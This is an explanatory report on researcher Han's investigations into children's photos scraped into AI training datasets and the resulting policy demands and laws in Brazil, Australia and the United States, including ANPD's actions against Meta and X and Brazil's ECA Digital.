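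LAION's and Human Rights Watch's figures are hard to reconcile. LAION recorded 399 links from Han, in batches of 41 and 358, and listed no separate Australian batch. The larger batch matches the number of Brazilian children exactly, although Human Rights Watch had announced only 170 Brazilian photos. LAION said that many of the links did not lead to anything it could confirm as sensitive, and that it had removed them all as a precaution. It agreed that some photos came with private information.

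Removing a link from the dataset does not change a model that developers have already trained on the picture. LAION urged laboratories to replace their old copies of the dataset but could not force them to. Han's method also works only on data that outsiders can open. LAION published its list and was criticised for what people found in it, but outsiders cannot inspect the training datasets that companies build in private, so parents cannot check whether those companies have used their child's photo.

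## Her policy demands, her press work and changes in law

Han wants laws that protect children's photos whether or not anyone finds them in a dataset. In her June 2024 Just Security article, she set out what such a law should contain. Human Rights Watch has since asked Brazil and Australia for much the same protections.

### What she asks lawmakers to do

Han's main demand is a ban on scraping children's personal data into AI systems. She also wants the law to ban digitally copying or manipulating a child's likeness (their face, voice or other recognisable features) without consent, and to let children who are harmed obtain justice and a remedy.

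The two bans cover different acts. A company could break the first by downloading a family blog, even if nobody made a deepfake from it, while a pupil could break the second by altering a classmate's photo that no developer had scraped.

When Han wrote the article, lawmakers in about two dozen US states had proposed bans on sexually explicit AI images of children. She called such efforts urgent but said they dealt with only "one symptom" of a deeper problem, which was that the law left children's data largely open to misuse. A law on sexual images would not cover some of her examples. Scammers had cloned children's voices to demand ransoms from their parents, and people had made videos in which missing or murdered children seemed to describe their own deaths. These cases support a broad ban on copying a child's likeness more strongly than a ban on scraping, because someone can make a fake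 from a few recordings of the victim.

Han's demand for a scraping ban also rests on a view about consent. In its 2024 submission on Brazil to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, Human Rights Watch argued that the way developers build and use AI leaves children and their guardians unable to consent meaningfully. In July 2026, 89 organisations, not including Human Rights Watch, signed 5Rights' joint statement *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, which cites Han's article. The statement would, however, allow AI training on children's images with explicit consent, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards and oversight. The two positions would have nearly the same effect on scraping, which is done without asking for consent. They differ more on cases where a hospital or school asks parents directly.

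A scraping ban would be hard to apply because a developer would have to work out which of several billion pictures show children. The software for that makes mistakes and has to analyse the pictures the law is meant to protect. Han's article does not address this problem.

Han rejects the idea that children must be harmed for technology to progress. In 2024, people had been able to create a picture by describing it for only about two years, so she thought societies could still choose how to develop and use AI.

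### Reaching the press, the public and the UN

Most people learn of Han's investigations through journalists. In 2022, Human Rights Watch gave 13 media outlets early access to the edtech findings so reporters could prepare their own stories. It also ran a campaign, #StudentsNotProducts, urging governments to protect pupils' data. Han gave interviews as the lead researcher, including one for the podcast episode *How learning platforms tracked kids during online school*, about trackers that could record a child's searches and doodles.

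Journalists also ask Han to comment on other people's decisions. When Brazil's data protection authority acted against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, Fortune (2024) described the findings about Brazilian children's photos and asked her for comment. Its summary mentioned AI-generated nude images right after the photos, although nobody had traced any such image to the photos she found.

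Before the UN committee reviews a country's record, campaign groups can suggest questions for it to put to the government. In the 2024 submission, Human Rights Watch suggested asking Brazil how it was checking that Meta complied, whether it would help children whose photos had been scraped get a remedy, and how it would prevent more scraping. The committee cannot force a government to change its law, but it can get the government's answers on the record.

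### Brazil's action against Meta

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) ordered Meta to stop training AI on personal data from its Brazilian users. Han responded the next day in Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Prevents Meta from Using People to Power Its AI* (2024). She wrote that two of the regulator's arguments "reflected" the organisation's recommendations. One was that children's data needed protection because using it in AI could cause harm. The other was purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation should not use data for a purpose people could not have expected when they shared it. Meta called the decision "a step backwards for innovation".

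Han did not claim that the regulator had relied on her findings, and nothing in independent accounts of the case suggests that it did. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, ANPD opened its inspection on its own initiative after Meta changed its privacy policy. It found that Meta had probably lacked a valid legal basis, told users too little, made it hard to opt out and failed to safeguard children's data. ANPD based these findings on Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD), which already required companies to handle children's data in the children's best interest.

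Lima and Augustini wrote in *O caso ANPD v. Meta* that a complaint from Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, had prompted the regulator to act. Neither they nor the Future of Privacy Forum mentions Human Rights Watch.

Han's research did, however, reach ANPD indirectly, through a complaint by Idec. Idec sent the complaint, *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial (IA)* (2024), to ANPD and two other authorities on 26 June, six days before the ban. Idec said that AI training on children's data was already happening and cited the Human Rights Watch photo findings in a footnote. The rest of the complaint was mostly about consumer rights, consent and competition. By the time Idec sent it, ANPD had already told a Brazilian news outlet that it would question Meta, and there is no evidence that Han's research changed the outcome.

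ANPD lifted the general ban on 30 August 2024, after Meta promised to notify users in advance and simplify the opt-out, but it kept the ban for data from people under 18. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that ANPD had not explained in its decision how Meta would keep children's data out, or what would happen to any it had already used. Human Rights Watch later described the remaining ban as covering "child users". If the ban covers only those users, it would not apply to a toddler's photo on a parent's account, and families had posted many of the photos Han found.

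In December 2024, the regulator also banned X, formerly Twitter, from using its child users' data to train AI or sharing the data with others to train generative AI, Human Rights Watch reported in *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* (2024). Both decisions concern what a platform does with data from its own service, so they do not stop an outside crawler from copying photos from a family blog.

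### What ECA Digital requires

Brazil's main new law on children's rights online is ECA Digital, which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed on 17 September 2025. It took effect in March 2026. According to an English translation published by Brazil's Ministry of Human Rights and Citizenship (2025), the law covers any digital product or service that is aimed at people under 18 or that they are likely to use, wherever the company is based.

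Under the law, a lesson website like those Han tested would have to start with its most protective privacy settings. If it used pupils' data for more than it needed to run the service, it would have to assess the risks and write a report that the regulator could request. The law would also bar it from profiling pupils (using their data to infer things such as their interests or family income) to target commercial advertising at them. Badillo (2025) notes in *Brazil's Digital ECA* that the LGPD did not expressly prohibit such profiling.

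The law does not ban trackers, though. A school site might still send data to another company and say it was only measuring performance, as some edtech companies told Human Rights Watch. The regulator would have to find out what the recipient did with the data, which Han's tests could not show.

The law also requires sites with pornography to check users' ages rather than just ask for them. Games aimed at children or likely to attract them may not sell loot boxes, which are paid-for random rewards. Accounts of children up to 16 must be linked to a guardian's account. Penalties include fines of up to 10% of a corporate group's revenue in Brazil, suspension, and a ban from operating.

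None of the duties on companies mentions scraping or AI training. The closest is Article 7, which bars companies from processing children's data in ways that cause or contribute to violations of their privacy or other rights. Human Rights Watch connects this rule with Han's photo findings. The rule could well apply to a social network that trains AI on its young users' posts, or to an image generator that children use.

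Article 7 of ECA Digital is less likely to apply to a group that compiles a dataset for researchers, because it binds only providers of services that children use or are likely to use. Badillo reads this to mean that a service not aimed at children counts as likely to be used by them only if it is attractive to them, easy for them to reach and a significant risk to them. A list of links for AI developers would probably fail this test because it would not attract children. ECA Digital therefore goes only part of the way towards the ban Han wants, unless the regulator or a court reads Article 7 broadly.

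The law goes further toward meeting her third demand. When a victim or their representative notifies a company of content that violates a child's rights, the company must remove it without waiting for a court order. This would help a girl whose classmates had posted a deepfake of her, although removal would not compensate her or stop copies from circulating elsewhere. The law does not generally ban copying a child's likeness. The risk is current in Brazil, where ANPD (2026) described a complaint that AI tools could alter any photo posted on X, including photos of children.

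### How much credit her work can take

Human Rights Watch said in *Brazil Passes Landmark Law to Protect Children Online* (2025) that two of the law's strongest provisions, the profiling ban and the rule in Article 7, "directly respond" to concerns from its investigations. It connected the profiling ban with the edtech studies. Han said in the same release that Brazilian children were "finally getting the protections they need".

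The profiling ban matches what Human Rights Watch recommended, but others had also worked towards the law. *Brazil is first Latin American country to enshrine age-appropriate design standards*, published by the children's digital rights organisation 5Rights, credits more than three years of research and campaigning by 5Rights and partners including Human Rights Watch and the Brazilian group Alana. 5Rights has an interest in presenting the law as a result of its own campaign. 5Rights also says the law puts into practice standards from the UN committee's 2021 general comment, which predates Han's edtech report.

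Two senators introduced the bill in 2022, so it did not originate in the photo findings of 2024, though these may have added to the case for it. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, Congress approved the law within days because of pressure from parents, after a well-known influencer published videos about the "adultization" of children online. But the Senate had already passed the bill unanimously in late 2024, so the videos explain the timing of the final approval in August 2025 better than they explain the law's contents.

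Han's investigations gave the campaign specific evidence from Brazil, particularly on school websites, which was probably useful to lawmakers. But it is not clear that Congress would have passed a weaker law, or none, without her investigations.

Han criticized parts of the bill in Human Rights Watch's *Brazil One Step Away from Protecting Children Online* (2025), which she wrote before Lula signed it. She questioned whether companies could link children's accounts to their guardians' while preserving children's privacy and their right to seek information. A teenager looking for help with abuse at home, for example, might not want a parent to know. She also wrote that technology companies had succeeded in weakening the bill, and listed the loot box ban and a duty of care towards children among the losses. The later release corrected the point about the loot box ban, which the Senate had restored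 in the final text.

### Encrypted messages and enforcement

Another objection is that the law has no exemption for services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *How Brazil's ECA Digital Can Protect Kids Without Compromising Encryption* (2025) called this the law's most significant weakness. Article 27 requires companies to remove and report apparent child sexual abuse, kidnapping and grooming that they detect, but does not make clear whether they must also look for it. If they must, a service such as WhatsApp might have to scan messages on users' phones before encrypting them, which would weaken everyone's security, including children's.

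The text gives some protection against this. Article 27 refers to content that a company has "detected", which suggests that the company need not search for more. Article 34 bars the regulations from authorising mass or indiscriminate surveillance. But companies would still benefit from a plain statement that they do not have to scan encrypted messages, which the NYU centre asked the regulator to provide.

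That regulator is ANPD, which the government has turned into a full regulatory agency with wider powers. ANPD's *Nota Informativa 3* (2026) describes a monitoring process to check how far companies have introduced the procedures and tools the rules require, including default settings and ways to handle content unsuitable for children. A related Brazilian government document extends the monitoring to app stores and states that the legal duties also apply to AI-based services.

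This kind of monitoring can lead to penalties, but the process may take years. ANPD opened a case in 2021 about how TikTok handled children's data. In August 2026, it was still dealing with an appeal by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and a vote favoured granting part of the appeal.

### Australia's planned code

Australia may come closer to meeting Han's first demand if its Children's Online Privacy Code includes the bans Human Rights Watch wants. The government published a draft of the code, a set of binding rules on children's personal data, in March 2026. The code was not yet final at the end of July, and Human Rights Watch (2026) expected the final version later in the year. The organisation asked for explicit bans on scraping children's photos and personal data for AI training and on digitally copying or manipulating their likenesses.

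Human Rights Watch made these requests after the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, responded to the reports of anonymous accounts misusing school photos. On 28 July, the commissioner urged schools to review how they share images. Human Rights Watch argued that the cases showed the danger of not explicitly banning scraping. The cases better support its second request, since a rule about training data would not stop someone from altering a picture taken from a school's page. A rule against manipulating children's likenesses might, if it applied to the companies offering tools for doing so as well as to the people using them.

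### The United States

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on children's data when Han called for one in 2024. The main existing law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. It does not cover teenagers, and it applies only to data collected from children themselves, which leaves out much of what Han found.

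One of Han's examples in Just Security was a photo of a baby whose name appeared in the image's web address. Data stored in the file gave the exact location of the baby's grandparents' house in rural Tennessee. The baby had not given any website her data, so the 1998 law offers her little protection.

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including images made with AI. Han had called this type of law urgent but insufficient. The act does not restrict the scraping of children's photos to train AI.
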